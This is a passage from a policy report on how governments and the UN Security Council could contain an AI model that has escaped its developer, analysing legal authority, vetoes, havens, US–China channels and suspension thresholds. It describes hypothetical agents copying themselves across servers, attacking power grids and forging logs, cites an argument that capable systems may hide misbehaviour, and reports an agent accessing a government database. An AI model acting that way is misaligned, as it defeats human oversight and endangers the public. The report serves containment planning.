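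B would then tell D what it had done, offer to compensate customers, and leave the server once it had stopped the model. Its main legal justification would be necessity, and it would cite D's refusal as a separate basis for a countermeasure. A Security Council resolution could provide stronger authority, but B might have to act before the council agreed to one.

Lawyers from friendly states could still disagree about this operation. A British lawyer might see no breach of sovereignty to justify, while a Norwegian lawyer would examine the operation's effects in D. A French lawyer might accept that B could rely on necessity but reject a countermeasure that A carried out on B's behalf, while an Estonian lawyer could support that countermeasure. If the agents had not yet attacked anything, B would also have to convince the lawyers that serious harm was likely, and the best evidence might be A's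 tests of what the model could do.

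## What the UN Security Council could order

An order from the UN Security Council would give B a stronger legal basis for acting against the server in D than a plea of necessity or a disputed right of self-defence. The Council has never ordered anyone to shut down an AI system. Five of its 15 members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms.

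### From a finding to a binding order

The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Before using them, it must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) describes this judgement as fundamentally political rather than strictly legal, so the Council does not have to convince a court before it acts.

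Article 41 of the UN Charter lets the Council order measures short of armed force. Its examples include the "complete or partial interruption" of rail, sea, air, postal and radio links and "other means of communication". Blocking internet traffic clearly fits that last phrase. The list is not exhaustive, so the Council could also order states to suspend servers. The Council used this power in March 1992, when it required all states, in resolution 748, to refuse flights to and from Libya, which would not hand over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland.

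If the Council considers Article 41 measures, which exclude armed force, to be inadequate, Article 42 lets it authorise action "by air, sea, or land forces". Some lawyers argue that this includes cyber operations. Article 41 would probably be enough for the Council to authorise B to pause a process on D's server, but an operation that destroyed machines might require Article 42.

Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges every member to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives that duty priority over other treaties. In the Lockerbie case, Libya argued that an aviation treaty let it try the suspects itself, but the International Court of Justice accepted at a preliminary stage that the Council's decision took priority. An order to block D's traffic would therefore override any trade agreement that would forbid it. To bind states, the order would need wording such as "decides that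 all states shall", because "urges" normally does not create a duty.

The Council gives its orders to states, which apply them to companies through national law. Once the Council has decided on Article 41 measures, the UN Participation Act of 1945 lets the US president cut communications between the United States and a foreign country, even without the threat of war that Section 706 requires. Britain's United Nations Act 1946 also lets the government make orders to carry out such measures. A cloud company in D would have to comply only if D's government passed the order on.

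### Whether an uncontrolled AI is a threat to the peace

In resolution 2177 of September 2014, the Council determined that the "unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa" threatened international peace and security, even though no state had attacked another. Council members feared that the disease would cause unrest and undo Liberia's and Sierra Leone's recovery from civil war. An escaped model that was cutting off electricity in several countries would fit this reasoning. However, the Council only urged states to send help and called on them to lift travel restrictions, so the resolution is a better precedent for finding a threat to peace than for issuing a binding order.

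The Council was more cautious about Covid-19. In July 2020, when the disease had killed about half a million people, resolution 2532 described it only as "likely to endanger" international peace. Members may therefore withhold an Article 39 finding even during a disaster that affects all of them.

The best precedents for orders to every state concern terrorism and weapons. Resolution 1373, adopted after the attacks of September 2001, required all states to freeze terrorists' assets, deny them safe haven and warn other states of attacks. It also created the Council's counter-terrorism system (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). In 2004, resolution 1540 required all states to adopt laws and controls to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. No such group had used a nuclear weapon, so the Council was acting against a danger that had not fully materialised.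 It could likewise order states to secure an escaped model's weights before the model did serious damage.

Both resolutions were written for human culprits, but a state can freeze an account or deny safe haven without convicting anyone. In 2004, some governments objected that the Council's 15 members were legislating for the whole world. That objection would be weaker against a temporary order about one identified model than against permanent rules for AI.

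The law therefore gives the Council wide discretion, but its members have not worked out how to use it. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* lists the implications of AI for Article 39 among five gaps in the Council's practice. The hardest case would be a model that had copied itself into three countries without harming anyone. Sponsors of a resolution would cite 1540, doubters would cite the Covid-19 wording, and the outcome might depend on whether A shared its tests of what the model could do.

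### A resolution for the four-state scenario

Suppose that agents in D are attacking B's electricity network and D has ignored a warning. The Council could adopt a resolution that would:

- determine that copies of the model outside its developer's control threaten international peace and security
- order D to pause the server at a listed address within six hours and preserve its disks
- order all states to make companies on their territory search for the model and suspend any machine running it
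- forbid anyone except authorised investigators to copy, sell or run the weights
- order states to block traffic to and from any listed server still running after the deadline
- give hospitals, emergency services and utilities time to move to other machines before a suspension affects them
- end the measures after 30 days unless the Council renews them

The addresses would have to go in a confidential annex, because agents could read a public resolution and move before the deadline. Even a public debate might warn them. B and C should therefore pause the copies on their own territory before the Council votes.

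Checking compliance would be difficult. The committees that oversee resolutions 1373 and 1540 rely heavily on reports that states write about themselves. Resolution 1373 gave states 90 days to submit their first report, and 1540 gave them six months. The Council used a more demanding method in 2013, when it ordered Syria to give up its chemical weapons and had inspectors from an existing international organisation verify their destruction. But Syria's declaration of its weapons was incomplete, and UN-backed investigators found that its forces used sarin again in 2017.

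No comparable inspection body exists for AI. The Council could appoint a team from national AI security institutes, give it logs from the developer and cloud companies, and require daily reports. The team could confirm that a listed server had stopped, but it could miss a hidden copy in D, as inspectors in Syria missed undeclared chemicals.

The expiry date would let a permanent member end the suspensions by vetoing their renewal, as Russia did in 2017 with the investigation into chemical attacks in Syria. Without an expiry date, a permanent member could keep the suspensions in force by vetoing their removal. Ending each suspension when the inspectors certified that the machine was clean would avoid both problems.

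Companies and customers would also need a way to challenge mistakes. In 2008, the EU's highest court annulled an asset freeze on a man the Security Council had listed as a supporter of terrorism, because he had no fair chance to contest the evidence. A business whose account the agents had hijacked could bring a similar case.

### How fast the Council can act

| Resolution | Starting point | Time to adoption | What the Council did |
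|---|---|---|---|
| 660 (1990) | Iraq invades Kuwait | Same day | Demanded withdrawal |
| 1368 (2001) | Attacks of 11 September | 1 day | Condemned the attacks |
| 661 (1990) | Iraq invades Kuwait | 4 days | Imposed a trade embargo |
| 1373 (2001) | Attacks of 11 September | 17 days | Imposed counter-terrorism duties on all states |
| 2118 (2013) | Chemical attack near Damascus | 37 days | Ordered Syria to give up its chemical weapons |
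| 2532 (2020) | World Health Organization calls Covid-19 a pandemic | Almost 4 months | Demanded ceasefires |
| 2177 (2014) | World Health Organization reports the Ebola outbreak | Almost 6 months | Urged states to help |
| 1540 (2004) | US president proposes a resolution | 7 months | Required controls on weapons of mass destruction |

The Council's quickest responses contained few practical instructions. Resolution 1368 recognised the right of self-defence and called terrorism a threat to the peace, but it imposed no sanctions. The Iraq embargo took four days even though Iraq had clearly invaded Kuwait, and an AI emergency would probably start with more uncertainty. Because the Council eventually agreed in these cases, they understate how long a contested resolution can take. A resolution on Covid-19 stalled for months, partly because the United States and China disagreed about mentioning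 the World Health Organization.

Even one day is a long time when a model can copy itself in minutes. The Council could do more in the following days, once B and C had stopped their copies and needed D to stop the rest.

### The Council's meetings on AI

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. China warned there that the technology should not become a "runaway horse" (ThePrint, *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*). An informal meeting followed in December 2023, and the United States held the second formal meeting in December 2024 (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). South Korea held an open debate in September 2025, and on 31 December Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and security (Stimson Center, *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*).

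Most of these discussions concerned weapons, disinformation and other uses of AI by people. On 23 September 2026, France chaired the first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database.

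The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told the Council that it faced a threat "that none can contain alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). He asked for a shared definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted rapid reporting and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Such channels would help the Council learn of an emergency sooner, but governments would still need a way to stop the system.

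An informal expert group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November, according to a later instalment of Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Six days later, the Council discussed AI and drones in war. The expert group could explain an incident to diplomats, but only the Council can adopt a binding order.

### The veto

A resolution needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it, but not by abstaining. A party to a dispute must abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto an order against itself.

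This is a serious obstacle because the United States and China have the most advanced AI developers. At the September meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or create a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls, while China called for more international cooperation (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Russia has also questioned how AI as a general theme relates to the Council's mandate, according to Security Council Report.

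Those positions concern permanent regulation. In an emergency, each government would also consider whose machines were at risk. If A were the United States and wanted help, it could sponsor the resolution. China and Russia might still demand technical details of the escaped model before voting for it, and the United States would hesitate to share them with rivals. If A wanted to hide its developer's failure, it could delay the resolution or remove any mention of the company. If D were a permanent member, or an ally that a permanent member wanted to protect, a veto would prevent the Council from ordering D to do anything.

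Despite a veto, nine members could still hold a public meeting and present evidence against D, because putting a subject on the agenda is a procedural decision. B and C could also continue to shut down servers on their own territory.

### The General Assembly and the Secretary-General

When a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can meet in an emergency special session under its "Uniting for Peace" resolution of 1950. Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine on 25 February 2022. The Assembly met three days later, and on 2 March, 141 states voted to demand that Russia withdraw. Russian troops stayed, because the Assembly can only recommend action.

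In the scenario, the Assembly could recommend that all states block the listed servers. The recommendation would help governments that had the legal power to block them but wanted political support. It would not oblige D to cooperate, and lawyers would dispute whether it permitted B to enter D's server.

Article 99 of the Charter lets the Secretary-General bring a threat to the Council's attention. António Guterres invoked it over Gaza on 6 December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed a resolution demanding a ceasefire. The Secretary-General cannot issue a shutdown order either, but could call D's leaders and offer neutral experts. D might accept their help more readily than A's.

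The UN also has a directory of government contacts for computer security incidents. Security Council Report found that 121 states had named a contact by January 2026. If D were one of them, A could call D's contact without waiting for a Security Council vote.

### Chatham House's proposals for agreeing in advance

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London research institute Chatham House, argues that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding agreements close to impossible in normal times. A crisis could briefly change governments' minds, so the paper recommends having draft agreements ready. One model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, for which a US-led draft existed years before countries were willing to adopt it.

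Chatham House wants each draft to settle the main obligations in advance, with separate modules that governments can adapt to the crisis. Crossing an agreed "red line" would trigger specific procedures, such as reporting a threat. The UN's digital technology office could write a protocol for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for a treaty. The paper also proposes emergency lines between governments, cross-border teams of technical experts, and national emergency powers that take effect under preset conditions.

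These ideas rest largely on three earlier crises. The response to the financial crisis of 2007–08 benefited from strong existing institutions and from harm that all major economies shared. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and a researcher stopped its spread that evening by buying a domain name. During the Covid-19 pandemic, disputes over the virus's origin and a weak World Health Organization hampered cooperation. Three cases are too few to show which conditions matter most, and Wilkinson and colleagues focus mainly on the rules governments write after a crisis. The comparison is still worrying for the four-state scenario, in which B suffers most, everyone blames A, and D may deny that it has the model.

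The permanent members could nevertheless agree in advance on a draft resolution with blanks for the model, the addresses and the deadline. Each could still veto it, but they would not have to start by arguing about wording. Chatham House expects consensus-based bodies to be too slow for an emergency, and binding global rules on autonomous systems to be decades away. The teams of technical experts it proposes are more promising for the first day of an emergency. AI security institutes in A, B and C could agree now on whom to call and which records to share, and act on that agreement even if the Council never voted.

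## States that refuse or are unable to act

If the Security Council never votes, each government decides for itself whether to shut down the copies on its territory. In the four-state scenario, state D does not cooperate. It may lack the ability to act, doubt the evidence, suspect a trick or hope to profit from the model. The other governments need to find out why, because an offer that reassures a suspicious government would not persuade one that wants the model for itself.

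### Why a government might not act

States that are unable to act are the easiest to deal with. In May 2000, the ILOVEYOU worm spread from Manila to millions of computers. Police soon found a suspect, but prosecutors had to drop the charges because the Philippines had no law against hacking. Its congress passed one about six weeks after the worm appeared. A government in this position may welcome foreign engineers, a draft court order or a call to the hosting company.

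A government may have good reason to doubt the evidence. In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran, and aircraft had taken off before a senior analyst caught the mistake, according to a CNN investigation summarised in 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026). Chinese officials who received an American warning about a rogue AI would want to see the underlying logs.

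Evidence can also arrive late, even for allies. An OpenAI agent accessed an Australian health database in June 2026, but OpenAI noticed only in August and told Australia on 10 September, according to a Chinese state television report (陈, 2026, *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*).

Fear of a trick is harder to overcome because rivals do use safety talks for other purposes. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former US officials argued in July that such talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can also read that argument. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, expect China to treat any pressure to restrict its open models as a covert attempt to hold back its industry. An American president would probably be just as suspicious of a request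 from Beijing to suspend a leading US model.

A government may also want the model. In 2015, the Dutch security company Fox-IT found that someone had used the GameOver Zeus botnet to search infected computers in Georgia, Turkey and Ukraine for government secrets. This suggests Russian intelligence had a reason to leave the botnet's operator alone. An escaped model would be far more valuable than a botnet, and a government that received a warning with the server's address would know where to find the weights.

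A government may not give its real reason for failing to act. If it says it lacks engineers, other governments can offer some. If it doubts the evidence, they can send the underlying logs. A government that rejects every offer addressing its objection probably has another motive.

### What one refusal costs

Suppose that ten states each have to act, and each does so independently with probability 0.9. The chance that all ten act is only about 35%:

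0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If ten states each had a 90% chance of acting and decided independently, all ten would act about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). But governments see much of the same evidence and watch one another, so their decisions are linked. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the evidence convinces no state, and that otherwise each state acts with probability 0.947, which keeps its overall chance at 90%. All ten then act about 55% of the time (0.95 × 0.947¹⁰). Rivalry could push the chance below 35% if one state becomes less willing to act because its rival has asked it to.

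Nor does every state have to act, only those where copies are running.

| Assumption | Chance that every necessary state acts |
|---|---|
| Ten states deciding independently, 0.9 each | 35% |
| Ten states, with a 5% chance that the evidence convinces nobody | 55% |
| Ten states that always make the same choice | 90% |
| Three states deciding independently, 0.9 each | 73% |
| Three states, two at 0.9 and a haven at 0.1 | 8% |

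The probabilities are invented, but they show that a single likely refusal can matter more than seven extra states that will probably cooperate.

How much a refusal weakens the search also depends on how much computing power the state has. If the United States refused, most of the world's AI hardware would go unsearched. But even a state with 0.1% of the world total at the end of 2025 would have had the equivalent of about 20,000 H100 chips, or 2,500 eight-chip servers, and the model could survive on one of those servers.

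### How long havens last

Governments have sheltered cybercriminals for years. Russia, whose constitution forbids extraditing its citizens, had not handed over Evgeniy Bogachev a decade after US prosecutors charged him over the GameOver Zeus botnet.

Pressure from a president has occasionally worked. In July 2021, the Russian-speaking REvil group attacked as many as 1,500 companies through Kaseya, a software supplier, and President Biden called Vladimir Putin to demand action. Russia arrested 14 suspected members six months later. It invaded Ukraine within six weeks of the arrests, and the cooperation collapsed. In 2025, a Russian court convicted four of the members and released them for time served.

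Some companies sell bulletproof hosting, a service in which they ignore complaints about what their customers host. McColo, a company in California, hosted the command servers of several large spam botnets. In November 2008, after a Washington Post reporter showed McColo's two main network suppliers what it was hosting, they disconnected it, and spam worldwide fell by at least half. A few days later, McColo came back online through another network for about 12 hours, long enough for the operators of the Rustock botnet to move control of it to Russia. Spam was back near its old level within about four months.

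Sanctions and police raids have taken longer. German police investigated a bulletproof host in a former military bunker for almost five years before raiding it in 2019, even though the bunker was in Germany. In July 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on Aeza Group, a Russian host. That November, it also sanctioned a British company that, according to the US Treasury, Aeza was using to move its infrastructure.

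Pressure on a haven's suppliers worked faster than pressure on the haven itself, but any gap gave the criminals time to move. McColo was back online for 12 hours, and in that time an escaped model could send out dozens of copies of itself. Responders should therefore assume that D's refusal will outlast the emergency, and concentrate on keeping the copy in D from spreading.

### Chinese computing power

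China depends less on foreign suppliers than McColo did. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which implies about a million H100-equivalents. That is as fast as roughly 125,000 servers with eight H200s each, and it excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

A growing share of China's AI chip supply is domestic. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 GB of memory, so eight of them could just hold the 1,000 GB model in the scenario. Huawei has also announced a 144 GB chip for late 2026. Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler of the US Commerce Department told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while press reports later put its plans for 2026 at about 600,000 of the 910C alone. Even 200,000 chips with the 910C's memory could hold 25,000 copies of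 the model. An escaped model written for Nvidia chips would first need to be adapted to run on Huawei's, though a capable agent might manage the programming.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That gap matters a great deal for training the most advanced models but much less for running one stolen copy of a model.

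Threatening to withhold chips would therefore achieve little in an emergency. A ban would not stop China from using the chips it already has, and any shortage would take months to have an effect. The United States has also used much of this leverage already. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Each restriction imposed for competitive reasons leaves the United States with less to threaten or offer in a crisis.

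Remote controls on chips could weaken the leverage further. In July 2025, after US lawmakers proposed tracking the location of exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any, but the suspicion gave Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei.

### US–China contacts since May 2026

The United States and China held one formal meeting on AI risks before 2026, in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander describe it as a mismatch, with the United States sending technical experts, China sending political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifting towards trade. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

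At the Beijing summit of 13–15 May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new AI dialogue. According to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Bessent said the dialogue would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He also said it could begin within four to eight weeks, but it took four months.

The dialogue took place on 20 September in New York, where Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, for trade talks that also covered AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). This put economic officials in charge of a subject that also needs cybersecurity experts.

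After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced another exchange by November and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical, though the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

The United States and China decided nothing specific about loss of control. Bessent had said the two sides would seek common ground on dangers such as runaway agents, according to 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). But a source close to China's negotiators said time had been too short and the details would have to wait until November. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, lists the open questions, including which behaviour counts as severe loss of control, which escapes governments must report and how quickly, and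 what happens if a government fails to report.

It is unclear whether the channel works yet. Former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd said around the start of October that, as far as he knew, it was running. Days earlier, 虎嗅网 had described it as still a concept and said the two sides disagreed over who decides what counts as a serious threat. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

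Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how that will work. The reported commitments do not define loss of control or set a deadline for alerts. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

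Chinese experts quoted by aisafetychina mostly support cooperation on a narrow set of dangers. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University recommends technical exchanges, joint or parallel exercises, and a way to communicate about incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao says China and the US should jointly assess cross-border risks, including loss of control over AI agents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wants cooperation on loss of control, but says China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US". An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign policy think tank, warns that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises.

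American experts disagree about how ambitious talks with China should be. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two countries to exchange testing methods regularly, without bargaining, and perhaps promise to call each other when something urgent happens. They cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favours agreements that constrain both countries' AI development, and the analyst Paul Triolo, who proposes a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. Triolo's proposal is the most useful for an emergency, because technicians who exchange testing methods still need to know when to call and what to ask for. Trump has been less enthusiastic, saying in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

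### Persuasion and pressure

B should first offer evidence that D can check for itself. If the agents have not altered the weights, D's technicians could match them to A's digital fingerprint without letting any foreigner see the machine. A private message is safer because a public accusation could make it humiliating for D to admit the copy exists. The main danger is that D keeps the weights, so B should send the server's address only when D's help is worth that risk.

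If D will not shut the server down, B could ask D to disconnect it from the internet. D would not have to destroy anything or admit foreign inspectors. A would still have lost its model to a rival, but the agents could no longer spread or attack anyone as long as D kept its word.

Joint inspection would provide better proof, but D could reasonably fear spying. In 1999, press reports revealed that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. To reduce that risk, D's own staff could operate the machine while foreign specialists watched a video feed that showed only the disputed server. If D were China, it would probably expect the same access to American data centres in a future case. A government that had refused such terms in advance would have to negotiate them during the emergency.

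Compensation is cheap compared with the damage an escaped model could do. A server costs about $300,000, so B could buy the machine and pay the customers who lost service. A hosting company or a poor state is most likely to accept such an offer, while a government that values the model itself is unlikely to. Paying also rewards delay, so B should pay only after D has stopped the server. Offering China better chips in return for a shutdown would be more controversial. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose trading chips for limits on Chinese models, even in ordinary talks.

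Sanctions work too slowly to stop a model on the first day, but the threat of them might persuade a hosting company to cooperate if it needs foreign banks or network suppliers. Sanctioning a large economy invites retaliation. Chinese law lets companies sue other companies that help enforce foreign sanctions against them, so a cloud company operating in both countries could face penalties whichever side it obeyed. On 30 November, the US government warned that recent moves by Beijing had made it riskier for companies in China to comply with American law, according to PBS News' *Trump administration issues new warning to U.S. companies about risks in China* (2026).

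Disconnection can contain a copy without D's consent if the neighbouring networks cooperate. They should block a single address first, then widen the block to a company, and finally to the whole country, if the agents move to other addresses. Each step cuts off more people who have nothing to do with the incident. D might treat a nationwide block as an economic attack and retaliate against the other countries' networks. The blocks also have to cover backup connections, which McColo used to come back online briefly.

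Force carries the greatest risk and may not eliminate the system. A strike could destroy a data centre but miss a copy on a disk in another building. Even a remote intrusion, whose legality lawyers dispute, could look like preparation for war if it reached a military network. The United States and China agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)), which might help either explain a limited operation before the other responds. Xiao warns that governments could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If the agents were already damaging D's networks, D might blame A, and an intrusion by A would seem to confirm that suspicion.

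## Deciding on a mass suspension when the threat is uncertain

Even governments that want to cooperate would have to decide how much to switch off before they knew whether the threat was real. The hardest choice is whether to order a mass suspension, which would halt many servers, most of which have nothing to do with the escaped model.

Authorities near a restless volcano face a similar choice about evacuation. Marzocchi and Woo (2007), in *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation*, observed that a few individuals usually make this decision subjectively, with little quantitative support. They proposed combining the probability of an eruption with a comparison of costs and benefits. Adapted to an escaped model, their approach would have officials suspend if:

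p × e × L > C

In this calculation, p is the probability that the threat is real, L is the harm it would do if nobody acted, e is the share of that harm that suspension would prevent, and C is the cost of suspending. Dividing C by e × L gives the lowest value of p at which suspension is worthwhile. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support*, which applies the method to the volcanic field under Auckland, New Zealand, calls this the break-even probability.

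The numbers in the next table are invented, including the $10 billion of harm that a real escape would do. The cost of the mass suspension is less than half the estimated direct losses from CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024.

| Step, lasting one day | Cost (C) | Share of harm prevented (e) | Break-even compared with doing nothing | Break-even compared with the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
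| Pause one suspicious account | $20,000 | 0.3 | 0.0007% | 0.0007% |
| Disconnect its whole data centre | $50 million | 0.4 | 1.25% | 5% |
| Pause every unverified AI server in several countries | $2 billion | 0.6 | 33% | 97.5% |

Comparing each step with doing nothing makes the drastic steps look better than they are. Disconnecting the data centre would prevent 40% of the harm. The mass suspension would prevent another 20%, or $2 billion, at an extra cost of $1.95 billion, so officials would need to be almost certain that the threat was real to justify it. If state D held a full copy that nobody could reach, the mass suspension would prevent even less harm and might not be worthwhile even if the threat were certain.

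### How reliable an alarm is

Suppose that cloud companies receive 100,000 alerts about possible escapes, and one in 1,000 is real. A test catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 90 of the 100 real cases, but also 999 of the 99,900 false ones. The chance that a flagged alert is real is therefore only about 8%:

90 ÷ (90 + 999) ≈ 0.083

The test is fairly accurate, but real cases are so rare that it produces eleven false alarms for each real case it finds, so an alert has about an 8% chance of being real. That is easily enough to justify pausing one account and is above the 5% needed to disconnect the data centre, but it is far too low for the mass suspension. Officials who wanted to be more than 50% sure before pausing an account would ignore every alert, including those for 90 real escapes.

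If a second test were as accurate as the first and made independent mistakes, an alert from both would have an 89% chance of being real. But a legitimate customer with an unusual workload might trigger both tests, so phoning the developer is more useful than scanning the same traffic again.

Earthquake warnings raise the same problem. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* adds up the cost of acting on alerts, both correct and false, and the damage from missed earthquakes. With eleven false alarms for each correct one, a protective step is worthwhile if it prevents damage of more than 12 times its cost, which cheap steps can easily do.

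Alarms may also perform worse in use than their designers intended. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluated monitors that stop and reset a robot when it seems likely to fail. One monitor caught 88% of failures, but stopping at every alarm would have been worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate were below about 1%. The researchers had set the monitor for a rate of 5%, and the actual rate was about 7%, so the stops did more harm than good. If the test for escaped models had a false-alarm rate of 7%, an alert would have only a 1.3% chance of being real, which is too low to justify disconnecting the data centre.

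Nobody knows what share of alerts would be real, and past incidents may be a poor guide. *The Law of Stop* relays an argument by Joseph Carlsmith that a more capable system may avoid the misbehaviour that people would notice and correct. If he is right, a year without incidents would be weak evidence of safety.

### Waiting for more information

A few hours would let investigators compare the developer's logs with the cloud companies' records, but the model could copy itself in the meantime. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, April 2026) applies an idea that the economists Arrow and Fisher developed in 1974 for irreversible environmental damage. They argued that keeping later choices open has extra value when better information is on its way. Officials can usually restart a paused server but may never recover copies that have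 spread, so this argument favours pausing first.

Suppose that cleaning the data centre would take ten days, at $50 million a day, and that investigators need 12 hours to find out whether the model is there. Disconnecting it at once would prevent $4 billion of harm, but waiting 12 hours would reduce that to $1 billion. With an 8.3% chance that the threat is real, the plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Average result compared with doing nothing |
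|---|---|
| Suspend for ten days, whatever investigators find | Loss of about $170 million |
| Wait 12 hours, then suspend for ten days if the threat is real | Gain of about $40 million |
| Suspend for 12 hours, then extend to ten days if the threat is real | Gain of about $270 million |

The early expiry date lowers the break-even probability from 12.5% to about 0.7%, because a false alarm no longer causes losses over the other nine and a half days. The Auckland figures show the same effect. If a life is worth NZ$4.46 million, *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* puts the break-even probability of a volcanic impact at 0.83% for a three-month evacuation and 0.28% for a one-month evacuation.

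A short suspension has this advantage only if investigators learn something before it expires. Otherwise officials face the same decision again 12 hours later, and they may find it easier to extend the suspension than to admit a mistake. The order should therefore specify what evidence would justify an extension. When the suspension expires, the cloud company could reconnect its other customers and keep the suspicious account paused, since that disrupts very little.

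### Errors when several states decide

Suppose that any of ten states can trigger an international shutdown, and that each wrongly believes one is necessary 5% of the time. If they judge independently, a false shutdown follows about 40% of the time:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If any state can trigger a mass suspension alone, the most alarmed state decides for the whole group, and a larger group is more likely to include one that is badly mistaken. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this problem arises even if everyone is unbiased and wants the best for all.

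The opposite error, failing to act on a real threat, occurs when any state can block action, as a permanent member can in the Security Council. The next table assumes that each state recognises a real threat 90% of the time.

| Who has to agree | Chance of a shutdown when there is no threat | Chance of a shutdown when the threat is real |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten states | 40% | Almost 100% |
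| Two of three authorised states | 0.7% | 97% |
| Six of ten states | Less than 0.001% | 99.8% |
| All ten states | Almost zero | 35% |

Unanimity is also slow. If each of the ten states independently had a 70% chance of answering within an hour, the chance of all ten doing so would be about 3%.

Voting helps much less when states share the same evidence. If all ten states rely on a developer's log that an agent has forged, they could all make the same mistake. An authorised group should therefore include at least one state with its own source of information, such as records from a cloud company on its territory.

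In a model with five decision-makers, Bostrom and colleagues find that majority voting comes close to the best possible result. If there is no time for a vote, they suggest acting only if a majority would probably agree. *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have often done great good, citing Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false warning of American missiles in 1983. Bostrom and colleagues accept that lone dissenters may have helped on balance, but suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. Petrov's case is a better argument for letting duty officers question an alarm than for letting one of them trigger a shutdown.

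State B still does not need a vote to pause a server on its own territory. One state's mistake is dangerous mainly when its decision stops machines outside its territory.

### Comparing decision rules

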